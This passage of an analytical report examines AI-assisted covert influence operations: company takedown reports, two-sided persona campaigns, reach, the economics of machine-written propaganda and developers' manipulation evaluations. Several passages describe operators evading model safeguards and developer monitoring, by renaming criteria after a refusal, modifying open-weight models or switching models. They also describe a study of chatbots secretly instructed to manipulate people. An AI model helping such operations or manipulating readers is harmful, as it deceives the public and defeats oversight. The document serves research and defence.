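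The best check would be whether a simulation can predict the results of experiments on people. For example, researchers could give simulated partisans the same extra posts that Piccardi and colleagues added to people's feeds, and see whether their ratings of the other party fell by about 2.5 degrees. They would need a model whose training data did not include the results. Even a good match would support the simulation only for a week of hostile posts on X, not for a campaign that lasted years.

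## Reports of operations that used language models

Influence operators have been showing machine-written posts to real people since at least 2024. Most of what we know comes from reports by the companies that supply the models or host the posts, describing operations they shut down. These reports are good evidence that covert operators now use AI routinely, but they include very few operations that argued both sides of an issue.

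### Personas on both sides

OpenAI's report of June 2025 describes an operation, probably Chinese, that the company named "Uncle Spam". Its operators used ChatGPT to write posts on both sides of divisive American issues and to make profile pictures for their personas. The same report covers the accounts that argued both for and against closing USAID. OpenAI has also reported on Storm-2035, an Iranian operation. Before the 2024 election, some of its accounts on X posed as American progressives and others as conservatives. In both cases the posts are consistent with a wish to divide Americans, but also with other motives, such as gaining followers in every camp.

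IntelEye's accounts for and against Netanyahu are harder to interpret. Former employees of NSO Group, an Israeli spyware firm, founded IntelEye, according to The Jerusalem Post's account of the New York Times investigation. IntelEye built its agents on DeepSeek, a Chinese model that anyone can download and modify. Maor Sellek, a co-founder, told the Times that IntelEye had bought 10,000 social media accounts and given them to the agents, but that only about 1,000 were operational. The agents commented on posts to boost engagement, but Sellek said they had little success. He described the work as defensive research, meant to show how people could misuse models with weak safeguards and to improve detection.

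IntelEye's explanation could be true. A company that wants to know whether a platform would catch its agents has to put them on the platform, and a tester who didn't care who won the election might well have them argue for both sides. But a test of detection doesn't need to involve a real election, and Israelis who argued with these accounts were arguing with software, whatever its owner intended. A prior agreement with the platforms, or a published study of what they failed to catch, would make the explanation much easier to believe.

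Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case with a more obvious commercial motive. LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, used Anthropic's model Claude to fill about 70 invented news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 fake commenters promoted the articles. The agency's software rewrote real news stories with a political slant, sometimes giving the same story opposite slants for different audiences.

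Anthropic concluded that the network's politics depended on who was paying. Its report doesn't say whether opposing versions of a story were meant for the same country. If the agency wrote a left-wing version for Brazilians and a right-wing one for the French, it was not promoting both sides of the same conflict.

Division seems an unlikely motive for this network, because Anthropic found signs of at least one client with a stake in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) and Rwanda. The sites published 318 articles about the DRC (under 4% of the total), which typically supported its government. On 11 September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict within three minutes of each other. In the first few weeks, most of the personas that followed the network's X accounts were connected with the DRC. The slanted stories about other countries may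 have been work for other clients, or padding that made the sites look like real newspapers and helped them rank higher in search results.

Spying is another reason to keep personas on both sides of a conflict. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it linked to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor. The user had Claude sort people on social media in Iran and the Gulf by location and politics. Claude also wrote posts in Persian, Arabic, English and German for personas that could pass as supporters or opponents of the Iranian regime. Anthropic interpreted this as preparation to "work both sides of the conflict".

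But someone who wants to join private groups in both camps also needs a convincing persona in each. In 2023 Forbidden Stories, a network of journalists, reported on an S2T brochure for a service in which fake accounts would enter WhatsApp and Telegram groups and collect lists of members. The operators would then try to break into the members' devices. A history of political posts would help such an account win trust. Anthropic lists the invented accounts as part of a "synthetic training corpus", which suggests that some of the material may have been training data for the software that sorted people by politics. Anthropic caught the project at its pilot stage and did not conclude that anyone had used those accounts in an operation.

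### How common such operations are

Company reports from 2026 give a rough idea of how often operators work both sides. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes nine separate operations and four more connected with Doppelganger, the Russian campaign behind the Social Design Agency's imitation news sites. Anthropic's report describes nine operations. OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), describes four. Its June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), covers the two Chinese campaigns about data centres and tariffs. Its October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, adds one operation from Russia and one from Iran.

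The table sorts these 30 operations by what the companies say about their content. A one-sided operation counts as divisive if it attacked a group of ordinary people, such as a religious minority, or tried to exploit tension between groups. The last column contains everything else, including attacks on a cause's opponents.

| Report | Operations | Two-sided | One-sided but divisive | Promotion of a cause |
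|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, August | 13 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Anthropic, September | 9 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| OpenAI, February | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| OpenAI, June | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI, October | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 30 | 1 | 5 | 24 |

The only two-sided operation is LKM's, and even that is doubtful. S2T's personas would make a second, but Anthropic treats that case as surveillance.

Most of the other operations simply promoted something. A Russian organisation backed a party in Armenia's parliamentary election. A Kenyan operator produced batches of 50 tweets praising the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and used the same method to advertise shops. A network that Meta traced to a Ukrainian living in Bulgaria supported Ukraine's army. One operation defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Rolling Stone's Argentine edition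 had written about Rudnev, so the operators commented under its music posts to complain about its journalism.

Two of the five divisive operations relied heavily on hostility between groups. One was a network run from Israel, probably for several clients, which Meta removed. It spread anti-immigrant and anti-Muslim material in France, Britain and Australia, and before France's 2026 municipal elections it invented local brands that warned of the country's "Islamization". About 248,000 accounts followed it on Instagram, but the operators ran automated accounts to inflate engagement, so we don't know how many followers were people.

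The other is the election platform that Anthropic traced to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. It used census data and millions of voter records to target arguments about race, religion and royalty in all 222 Malaysian parliamentary constituencies. It also worked for one side, since somebody requested a million artificial views for the sitting prime minister's account. BBS presented the platform as a tool against disinformation. That label is therefore weak evidence, though IntelEye's similar explanation could still be true.

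Division was a small part of the work in the remaining three. Iranian state institutions produced many kinds of propaganda, including material against the Bahá'í, a persecuted religious minority. The Chinese operators who wrote about tariffs also repeated claims about Jewish control of public opinion. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement described more than 100 tactics for silencing critics, including stoking tensions within dissident communities. That tactic is division in the strict sense, but it targeted exile communities rather than a country. The FBI's letters to the Black Panthers are a closer precedent than anything the Internet Research Agency did.

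This middle group shrinks to two operations if division has to be a main part of the work, and more than doubles if attacks on rival parties and movements count. The Bangladeshi operation, for example, accused opposition parties and student protest leaders of being foreign agents, and Iranians posing as American activists attacked Republicans. The number of two-sided operations hardly depends on these definitions.

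One two-sided operation in 30 is a lower rate than the 11% that Martin and colleagues found among foreign operations of the 2010s, but the difference could easily be chance. If the true share were still 11%, a random sample of 30 would contain at most one about one time in seven. These 30 also weren't chosen at random, so they can't show whether two-sided operations have become rarer. They do suggest that Uncle Spam and IntelEye are not typical of how operators use AI.

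A company's commentary can also make an operation sound more divisive than its posts were. In its June report, OpenAI says that foreign operators have long used local issues to build credibility, "amplify divisions or exacerbate public distrust". But the posts about data centres gave Americans no particular reason to hate each other, though they could make people angry at technology companies. They said that ordinary households were paying for AI through their electricity bills, and they linked to genuine news stories about a grid operator's prices.

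### How far the operations spread

The usual measure of an operation's reach is the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published at the Brookings Institution in 2020. It has six categories, based on how far content travels from the accounts that first posted it. Anthropic and OpenAI have published 15 ratings for the operations in the table above.

| Category | How far the content has spread | Operations |
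|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | The Kenyan tweets; the Chinese campaign about tariffs |
| 2 | Several platforms without reaching real communities, or several communities on one platform | LKM's news sites; the Malaysian platform; an exiled Iranian opposition group |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Iranian state institutions; fake news for Bangladesh's Awami League; a campaign from the United Arab Emirates against the Muslim Brotherhood; Rybar, a Russian network; the International Burke Institute, a fake Russian think tank |
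| 4 | Mainstream media | A Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic; the defence of Rudnev; Russian articles on African news sites; one of OpenAI's October cases |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people pass it on | The other October case |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None |

Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, describes the two October ratings as the first time OpenAI had reported high-impact influence campaigns. Both operations relied on real people as well as ChatGPT. The Russian operation set up a "Social Research Center" that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The center recruited local staff who apparently did not know whom they were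 working for, and much of what it published was their own research. The operators mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation, though they also seem to have tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to edit and pitch nearly 100 articles, which real outlets published under the names of invented journalists, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026).

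The scale can be misleading about audience size. The Facebook pages that defended Rudnev typically had a few hundred followers, and their posts got fewer than ten reactions. OpenAI still put the operation at the low end of Category 4, because some regional news sites in Argentina had published its articles. Far more people probably saw Rybar's posts, since its main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, but OpenAI put Rybar in Category 3 because it saw no mainstream outlet pick up the content.

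The scale also doesn't measure hostility. An operation that made two halves of a neighbourhood Facebook group hate each other would stay in Category 1 unless it called for violence, while a dull article about an arms manufacturer would reach Category 4 if a newspaper printed it.

#### What made posts travel

The number of views a machine-written post gets seems to depend more on the account that posts it than on the quality of the text. A user who wrote for Rybar once had ChatGPT generate seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most viewed got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least viewed got 57 on an account with 827. Views differed by a factor of about 2,600 and followers by about 725, so account size probably explains most of the gap, as OpenAI suggests. Six tweets are a small sample, and the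 texts weren't identical, but slight differences in wording seem unlikely to explain the rest.

Large numbers of posts achieved little without an established audience. The Chinese law enforcement user recorded that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts (less than 0.3%) had received over 300 shares or comments. These were the unit's own figures, and it had no reason to understate them.

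Anthropic likewise found that most of the content it traced drew little or no genuine engagement, and that the widest reach came through state media. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write scripts and posts for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Wagner Group had set up in 2017. The operator also had Claude draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and score the staff's articles to help decide whom to dismiss. Using the model made the newsroom cheaper to run and more obedient, but the station already had a frequency and listeners.

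Graphika reached a similar view in *Cheap Tricks*, its November 2025 report on AI in influence operations. Graphika found that operators were using AI to produce more, but much of the output was crude and few real people engaged with it. Some of the 2026 material is also crude. In one Russian-commissioned article published by a Ghanaian website, somebody had removed the dashes that might have shown that ChatGPT wrote it, which left the sentences garbled. A Telegram channel called American Observer promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

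Yet American Observer belonged to a group of channels that generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). Either many people don't mind strange English, or many of the followers were not American or were bots.

### What the companies can and can't see

American Observer was connected with the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be based in Israel and published an index that ranked countries by their "sovereignty". The institute is the one operation that clearly appears in reports by two of the companies, so it shows how much each of them misses. Meta found 24 accounts and pages with about 400 followers in total, which alone would suggest that the institute had almost no audience. OpenAI, which had noticed the operators because they used ChatGPT for promotional posts, followed them to Telegram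 and found the larger channels. It also checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of other people's work, including one about migration that the site attributed to an Australian professor of food science.

A partial view can make a two-sided operation look one-sided, as Hultquist warned about the Internet Research Agency's successors. AI developers can now be misled in the same way. If an operator uses ChatGPT to write for one camp and another company's model to write for the other, each developer will see a campaign for a single cause. Operators do mix models. The user behind the Russian articles on African news sites, for example, also used Google's Gemini.

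The prompts that developers see can be better evidence of intent than posts, because operators have to tell a model what they want. That same user asked for an article proposing Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize and explained that it was meant to annoy Donald Trump's team. The operator in Bangladesh wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Such prompts are more like internal memos than tweets, and investigators can read them without a leak or a search warrant.

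But operators have reasons to mislead the model too. When Claude objected to the political scoring of staff in the Central African Republic, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and carried on. Outsiders also see only the parts of the prompts that a company chooses to quote, much as they see only the passages that prosecutors select from seized files.

The companies also choose which operations to write about. Anthropic says that its published cases are the most notable and novel ones it found, not typical misuse. Two-sided operations are probably less common among the cases it detects than among those it publishes, because investigators would want to publish something as unusual as an operator arguing with itself. Companies may have commercial reasons for their choices too. To its credit, OpenAI says in its June report that the American debate over data centres is legitimate and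 that the campaign failed. But OpenAI needs a great many data centres, so it still benefits if the public associates opposition to them with Chinese propaganda.

#### Models that nobody else can watch

An operator can avoid a developer's scrutiny by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer then never sees the prompts and can't ban the user. US officials told the New York Times that the Chinese, Iranian and Israeli groups in its investigation had modified such models to get around safeguards. That investigation revealed IntelEye's agents, which DeepSeek would have had no way to detect if IntelEye ran the model on its own machines.

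OpenAI's February report shows that a refusal may achieve little on its own. In October 2025 the Chinese law enforcement user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. The model refused. By the end of the month the user had returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI could connect the two requests only because the user came back for this edit. Other reports from the user mentioned experiments with DeepSeek and Qwen, both Chinese open-weight models, though OpenAI couldn't confirm the experiments.

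Developers' reports therefore probably include too many careless operators and too few who run their own models. It is unknown whether operators who run their own models argue both sides more often. Some might, since a local model lets them write for both camps without an AI company noticing.

Meta's cases help show whether two-sided operations are uncommon or just invisible to model developers, because Meta finds networks by how their accounts behave, not by which model they use. It identified some form of generative AI in all 13 networks it described, although in some it may have seen only AI-made pictures. None of the 13 appears to have been two-sided, which is the best evidence that such operations really are uncommon. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Meta's rules concern false identities rather than content, and its descriptions of most networks are only a paragraph or two long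 and might leave out a minority of posts for the other side.

Meta also wrote in August that it had not yet seen threat actors use autonomous agents on a large scale. A month later the Times reported that agents had opened networks of fake accounts on several platforms, including Facebook and Instagram. Both statements could be true, since a few thousand accounts are not many on platforms of that size. But Meta may also have missed some of the accounts, and it is most likely to miss those run by the agents that are best at passing for people.

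## What language models change in the cost of working several sides

An operator who argues both sides of a conflict has to pass as a member of both camps and find an audience in each. Before language models, this required writers who knew both camps well. If models have made it cheap to add a second side, two-sided operations could become more common than they appear in the 2026 company reports. Whether models have made it cheap depends on what operators spend their money on.

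| Cost | What the operator pays for | What a language model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Posts, comments, articles and pictures | Lowers the cost a great deal |
| Knowledge | Staff who know each camp's language, jokes and grievances | Lowers the cost by an uncertain amount |
| Accounts | Opening or buying accounts and keeping them running | Little by itself, though agents can do some of the work |
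| Distribution | Advertisements, influencers and the time it takes to win followers | Little, apart from automated comments that boost a post |
| Losses to detection | Replacing the accounts and audiences that a platform removes | Hides copied text and bad grammar, but not most other signals |

### What a post costs

Micah Musser's *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) covers only the first row. It compares an employee who writes posts with one who checks a model's drafts. A writer who earns w an hour and produces L posts an hour costs w/L per post. Musser took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour from job advertisements and press reports about Russian troll farms, which gives an average cost of $0.44 per post.

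An employee with a model can check α times as many drafts in an hour as they could write posts. Running the model costs IC per draft, and a share p of the drafts is good enough to use. The model saves money if

(w/(αL) + IC)/p < w/L

Let α be how many times faster it is to check a draft than to write one, and p the share of the model's drafts that are usable. Because the inference cost (IC) is at most a few cents, the model saves the operator money roughly when α is greater than 1/p. If checking is four times as fast as writing, the operator breaks even when one draft in four is usable.

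Musser had little evidence about α, so he let it vary from 2 to 10, a range taken from studies of programmers who use AI. Across 10,000 random combinations of values, using the model began to save money, on average, when about 25% of its drafts were usable (95% interval 12% to 51%). When 75% were usable, content cost roughly 70% less, saving about $3 million over 10 million posts. That saving is also very uncertain, with an interval from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

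Developers can make their models more expensive to misuse by watching for propaganda and banning the people who produce it. Musser assumes that each draft has some chance of leading to a ban, and that regaining access takes between half an hour and two hours of an employee's time. If the operator's only alternative is human writers, the developer has to catch about 4% of drafts to make the operator give up on the model.

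Monitoring achieves much less if the operator can switch to an open-weight model, because it can never cost the operator more than the difference between the two models. Suppose 75% of the commercial model's drafts are usable and 70% of the open one's. With Musser's average values, a usable post costs about 13 cents from the first and 14 cents from the second. Perfect monitoring would therefore add about a cent per post, or roughly $100,000 over 10 million posts. (Musser gives $740,000 for this comparison, which is hard to reconcile with those averages, or with the paper's estimate of under $250,000 for a wider gap between models.)

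In 2023, Musser expected most campaigns to keep a human reviewer, whose wages made up most of the remaining cost. But *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), which reprints a New York Times investigation, describes agents that worked with very little human involvement. By Musser's figures, a post produced without a reviewer costs about one cent, 97% less than one written by a human.

Open models are also now good enough that operators can use them to avoid monitoring, as those agents and the small models in Olejnik's experiment show. But the agents' campaigns were crude, so operators may not want the cheapest possible posts.

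### A Russian site that switched to AI

The best evidence from a real operation comes from *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), a study of DC Weekly, a Russian-linked site that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023 the site's operators mostly copied articles from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site. Then they started using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers dated the change to 20 September because the model's notes to its user began to appear in published articles. In one note, the model wrote that the article favoured Republicans and Trump and portrayed Democrats and Biden negatively.

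After the switch, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busiest earlier period, on a wider range of topics. To see whether quality had suffered, the researchers had 880 Americans read articles about the war in Ukraine, using ten from before the switch and ten from after it. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not significant, and readers found the site about equally credible in both periods.

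This shows that a propaganda site can use AI to publish much more without an obvious loss of quality. It does not test Musser's estimate of the savings, because the operators had been copying articles, which is cheaper than writing them. Nobody outside the operation knows what it spent, and AI may have raised the cost per article. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that other things could also have changed at the site in September 2023.

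The operators clearly gained control over the slant. Someone who copies articles has to find one that already has the right view and tone. An operator with a model can start from a mainstream story, choose the tone, and just as easily generate a second version for the other camp. DC Weekly seems to have wanted only one version, but the French agency LKM sometimes gave the same story opposite slants.

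The rewritten articles probably served mainly to make the site look real. Among them, the operators placed more than a dozen carefully crafted false stories, most of them about corruption in Ukraine. One claimed that Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated it on social media. The model therefore helped most with the rewritten articles, which added less to the site's reach than the invented stories did.

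### The price of a second side

Suppose an operator spends 40 units on content for one camp and 60 on accounts and distribution. The table shows how the total cost of targeting one camp or two changes as these costs fall.

| What changes | Content per side | Accounts and distribution per side | One side | Two sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 60 | 100 | 200 |
| Content costs 70% less | 12 | 60 | 72 | 144 |
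| Content costs 97% less | 1.2 | 60 | 61.2 | 122.4 |
| Content costs 70% less, everything else 37% less | 12 | 38 | 50 | 100 |

With Musser's 70% saving on content, working two sides costs 144 units, which is 28% less than before but 44% more than working one side used to cost. Even if content were free, working two sides would cost 120 units.

These proportions are invented, and content's real share may be well below 40%. In Linvill and Warren's data, the Internet Research Agency sent about 60,000 tweets a month, and it published about 5,000 posts a month on Facebook and Instagram in 2016. At $0.44 each, these tweets and posts would cost about $29,000 a month, or 11% to 17% of what the agency's American project probably cost. The estimate is rough because a video takes far more work than a tweet and the figures for both budget and output are incomplete. But if content accounts for only 15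 of the 100 units each side costs, a 70% saving on content lowers the cost of working two sides from 200 to 179, or about 10%.

The table also shows that two sides always cost twice as much as one. An operator who saves money on content could spend it on a second camp or just as well on reaching more people in the first. Cheaper writing therefore makes larger operations more attractive without favouring two-sided ones.

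An operator's staff have to learn about each new camp they target, but not for each new post. Staff who publish 10,000 posts for gun owners need to understand gun owners. If half of those posts go to supporters of gun control instead, the staff need to understand both groups, although they write no more than before. A language model that can already write the way both groups talk removes most of that extra learning, and this is the strongest reason to expect more two-sided operations.

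Models seem to provide some of this knowledge. Axios notes that they help foreign operators overcome the language barriers that used to give them away. In *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026), Senator Mark Warner says that AI tools can also help foreign actors identify audiences to target. But Musser warned that models may struggle to imitate the way small groups talk, and the operator needs somebody who can tell when they fail. A reviewer who doesn't know the camp will approve nearly every draft. In Musser's equation, that high approval rate would look like a more reliable model, even though the posts are no better.

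### Whether division needs less quality

Dividing people is plausibly cheaper than converting them, because it can work with worse posts. To change someone's mind about tariffs, a persona probably needs claims that survive a quick check, a position that stays the same from week to week, and the reader's trust, whereas an insult may be enough to make that reader angry. Musser, and separately Wack and colleagues, make a similar point about campaigns that flood a conversation to distract people, where the quality of each post hardly matters.

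But this argument was stronger before language models, because lower standards mainly save money on content, which models have already made cheap. In the example above, an operator who stops checking posts altogether cuts the cost of working two sides from 144 units to about 122. When people wrote everything, content for two sides cost 80 units, so lower standards could save much more.

We also can't learn much about division from flooding, because flooding can work even if nobody reads the posts closely. But an operator who wants to make a group angrier from the inside needs its members to accept the persona as one of their own. The Internet Research Agency filled most of its pages with friendly messages of solidarity, which took as much patience and consistency as trying to convert people would have.

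Posing as an obnoxious outsider is easier than posing as a member of the target group. A fake cyclist who insults drivers only has to convince drivers, who don't know much about how cyclists talk to each other. A model's stereotype of a cyclist might even work better than an accurate imitation. The argument that low-quality text is enough to divide people is most convincing in this case.

The fake cyclist still has to compete with real cyclists who are just as rude, and Piccardi and colleagues found plenty of hostile posts in ordinary feeds. An operator can repost genuine anger for free, with the right slang and a real person behind it. A language model saves such an operator very little, because the content was already free and the operator still has to pay to get people to see it.

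Working both sides also increases the risk of losing every account at once. Suppose a platform has a 20% chance of discovering each half of an operation in a given year. If the halves have nothing in common, the operator loses 20% of the accounts on average. If they share servers or payment details, so that finding one half exposes the other, the chance of losing all the accounts is 1 − 0.8² = 36%.

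An operator can reduce this risk by keeping the two halves apart. Meta describes an Iranian network aimed at Azerbaijan that used different people and devices for each of its invented media brands. That network wasn't two-sided, but the same precaution would work for one that was. It costs more, because the two halves can't share staff or equipment.

An operator who wants to divide people may mind exposure less than one who wants to convert them. Schroeder and colleagues suggest in their article on AI swarms that some operators may even welcome it, and Rid's argument implies much the same. But an exposed operator still has to replace the lost accounts and followers. Overall, language models probably make division cheaper when the aim is to impersonate an unpleasant opponent, but not much cheaper when the operator has to gain acceptance in each camp.

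### Whether agents lower the other costs

In the example, working two sides would cost what working one side used to if accounts and distribution also became 37% cheaper. A 37% reduction isn't enormous, so much depends on whether AI agents can do more than write.

Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with persistent identities and memories that pursue shared objectives while varying what they say. The agents adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. They argue that cost, pace and the difficulty of revising their approach limited human operations such as the Internet Research Agency's. A swarm could map a social network to find receptive communities, test huge numbers of messages and stay in a community for months.

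If all this worked, it would make knowledge and distribution cheaper as well as content. But Schroeder and colleagues say the resulting harms depend on how platforms and governments respond, and most of the capabilities they describe have not yet appeared together in a known operation. *IO Factory* (Schroeder, 2026) describes software that can run simulated campaigns with up to 100,000 agents. This shows that coordinating so many agents is feasible, but because the audience was simulated too, it provides little evidence about whether they would influence real people.

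#### Accounts and detection

Operators can get accounts cheaply without AI agents. Meta removed about 575,000 Facebook accounts that had been created in bulk, mostly in Pakistan. Most were dormant, and Meta believes their creators were storing them until they looked old enough to be convincing. Meta classed the accounts as stock for scammers and did not connect them with an influence operation, but influence operators appear to use the same kind of supplier. A network run from France and Spain, probably for Russian clients, used some fake profiles that seem to have come from account farms.

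Schroeder and colleagues also point to a commercial market that sells everything from fake likes to complete influence operations at very low prices. Ordinary scripts can already mass-produce accounts, so agents would save more on keeping them active and believable. If most accounts never work, as with the 10,000 that IntelEye bought, the purchase price can be a small part of the cost.

Dormant accounts are hard to catch because they don't do anything suspicious. The Pakistani accounts were exposed partly by their Hindi names, which combined words in ways a native speaker would be unlikely to. A language model could easily produce better names. Meta also found unusual patterns in how the accounts had registered, which better names wouldn't hide.

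Models have also made repeated text a less reliable sign that accounts are connected. Operators used to have many accounts post the same text, a practice known as "CopyPasta", which made the accounts easy to link. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* examines how operators can use AI to reword a message instead. A two-sided operation may be even harder to spot from its text because its accounts contradict each other. The devices, registrations and payments behind the accounts could still expose it.

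Meta thinks behavioural detection still works. It says it identified all the networks in its August report through behaviour, technical traces and connections between accounts, even though the networks used AI. This is good evidence that well-written posts don't protect an operation whose accounts behave suspiciously. But it can't show how many operations Meta missed, and Meta doesn't expect defenders to keep their advantage indefinitely.

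#### Distribution

Meta's advertising figures suggest that AI doesn't make an audience cheap. The operators of the fake International Burke Institute spent about $6,400 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements and had about 400 followers on those platforms, or $16 per follower. The network run from France and Spain spent about $21,400 and had about 190,000 followers, or 11 cents per follower. Both used AI, so something other than cheap content must explain most of the difference. These figures don't fully measure value for money, because advertisements can also reach people who never follow a page.

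The operators of Doppelganger produced very large numbers of advertisements, but Meta says it typically blocked them before anyone saw them. Saving 70% on each advertisement would not help an operation if its advertisements were still blocked this way.

The network that Meta traced to Israel is a better example of automation replacing spending on distribution. It spent only about $100 on advertisements and relied on automated accounts to post AI-written comments meant to help its main pages reach more people. It's unclear how well this worked, but this kind of saving would matter most to a two-sided operator, because the same software could promote pages in both camps.

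Operators can also pay people who already have an audience. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Linvill and Warren, who also worked on the DC Weekly study, explain how the Russian campaign Storm-1516 does this. Its operators invent a story and use influencers to introduce it to communities that are likely to believe it. The researchers tracked 11 stories about Zelensky's supposed extravagance by counting posts that paired his name with a word specific to the story, such as "Cartier". On average, each story made up about 8% of all discussion of Zelensky on X in the week after it appeared.

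That is an impressive result for a distribution method that relies on human influencers, but it measures what people talked about, so someone who mocked the Cartier story would count as much as someone who believed it. The campaign also attacked one man from one direction. To work both sides this way, an operator would need to find influencers in each camp and invent stories suited to it.

Getting a false claim into a chatbot's answers may be a cheaper way to spread it, since the operator doesn't need followers. In October 2026 a fake video, which researchers linked to Russia, accused James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the video. This method seems more useful for damaging a candidate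 than for making two camps hate each other, since people would have to ask the chatbot about the subject before seeing the claim.

DiResta (*Production, Persuasion, and Power*, 2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but says it remains uncertain whether these campaigns influence public opinion. She also mentions that Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, so AI can save money on planning too. These savings lower the cost of producing a given amount of hostility only if the additional posts reach people and affect them.

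Cheap content could make distribution more expensive. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that as machine-written posts fill people's feeds, readers and ranking algorithms may rely more on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame, which new personas lack. Operators would then have more reason to pay established influencers, and an operator working both sides would need influencers in both camps.

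## How misuse evaluations could measure division

A misuse evaluation tests how much an AI model would help someone cause harm. Developers usually run these tests before releasing a model, mainly to learn whether it would help people make biological weapons or break into computers. Some also test for manipulation and influence operations. Those tests mostly score whether the model changes people's minds or agrees to help, so a model that was very good at making two groups hate each other might not get an unusual score.

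### What developers test now

In December 2023 OpenAI named persuasion as one of four risks it would track and grade from low to critical. It dropped persuasion in April 2025 because it decided that persuasion did not fit the criteria in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under that framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, tests can measure it, existing tools could not already do the same thing, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

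Division probably doesn't meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm either. Making division cheaper could count as a new harm, because OpenAI includes harms that were possible before but not at the same cost or scale. But hostility that grows by a degree or so a year doesn't kill thousands of people at any identifiable moment. OpenAI's decision therefore follows from its definition. The definition is easier to criticise than the decision, because a harm that builds up slowly through many small operations is unlikely to meet it, however large the total becomes.

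OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules against political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna, an AI policy researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that the company might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). The framework lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. It sets three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, and calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. Without tiers, no level of skill at dividing or converting people would trigger a response before release.

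Google DeepMind (2025) took the opposite course and added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, over the course of interactions with the model, in a way that could reasonably lead to severe harm. This threshold is exploratory too. People who argue with a persona run by the model are presumably interacting with the model, but most of an influence operation's audience only reads the persona's posts, which may not count as interaction.

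#### Google DeepMind's human studies

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Each participant considered a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement. About a third talked to a chatbot secretly instructed to push one option by manipulative means. Another third talked to a chatbot that had a secret goal but no instruction to manipulate, and the rest read cards with one-sided information.

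The researchers scored whether people moved toward the chatbot's goal and whether they then acted on their view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. On public policy, both chatbots changed more people's beliefs than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two chatbots. Both scores measure conversion, like the measures in the persuasion trials.

One of them, by Akbulut and colleagues, does come close to measuring division, because it reports separately on people whom the chatbot pushed further in the direction they already leaned. If supporters and opponents of a policy each talked to a chatbot that argued for their own side, and both became firmer, their views moved further apart. But the measure records whether people moved, not how far, so it can't show how much the gap grew. The main outcomes also don't include what participants thought of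 people on the other side.

The study also used a language model to check the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including "othering and maligning". At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of responses from the chatbot told to manipulate and in 8.8% of those from the other chatbot. Othering was among the three most common tactics. This is probably the closest thing to a division score in a developer's published tests, but it measures what the model wrote rather than how readers felt about the people it maligned.

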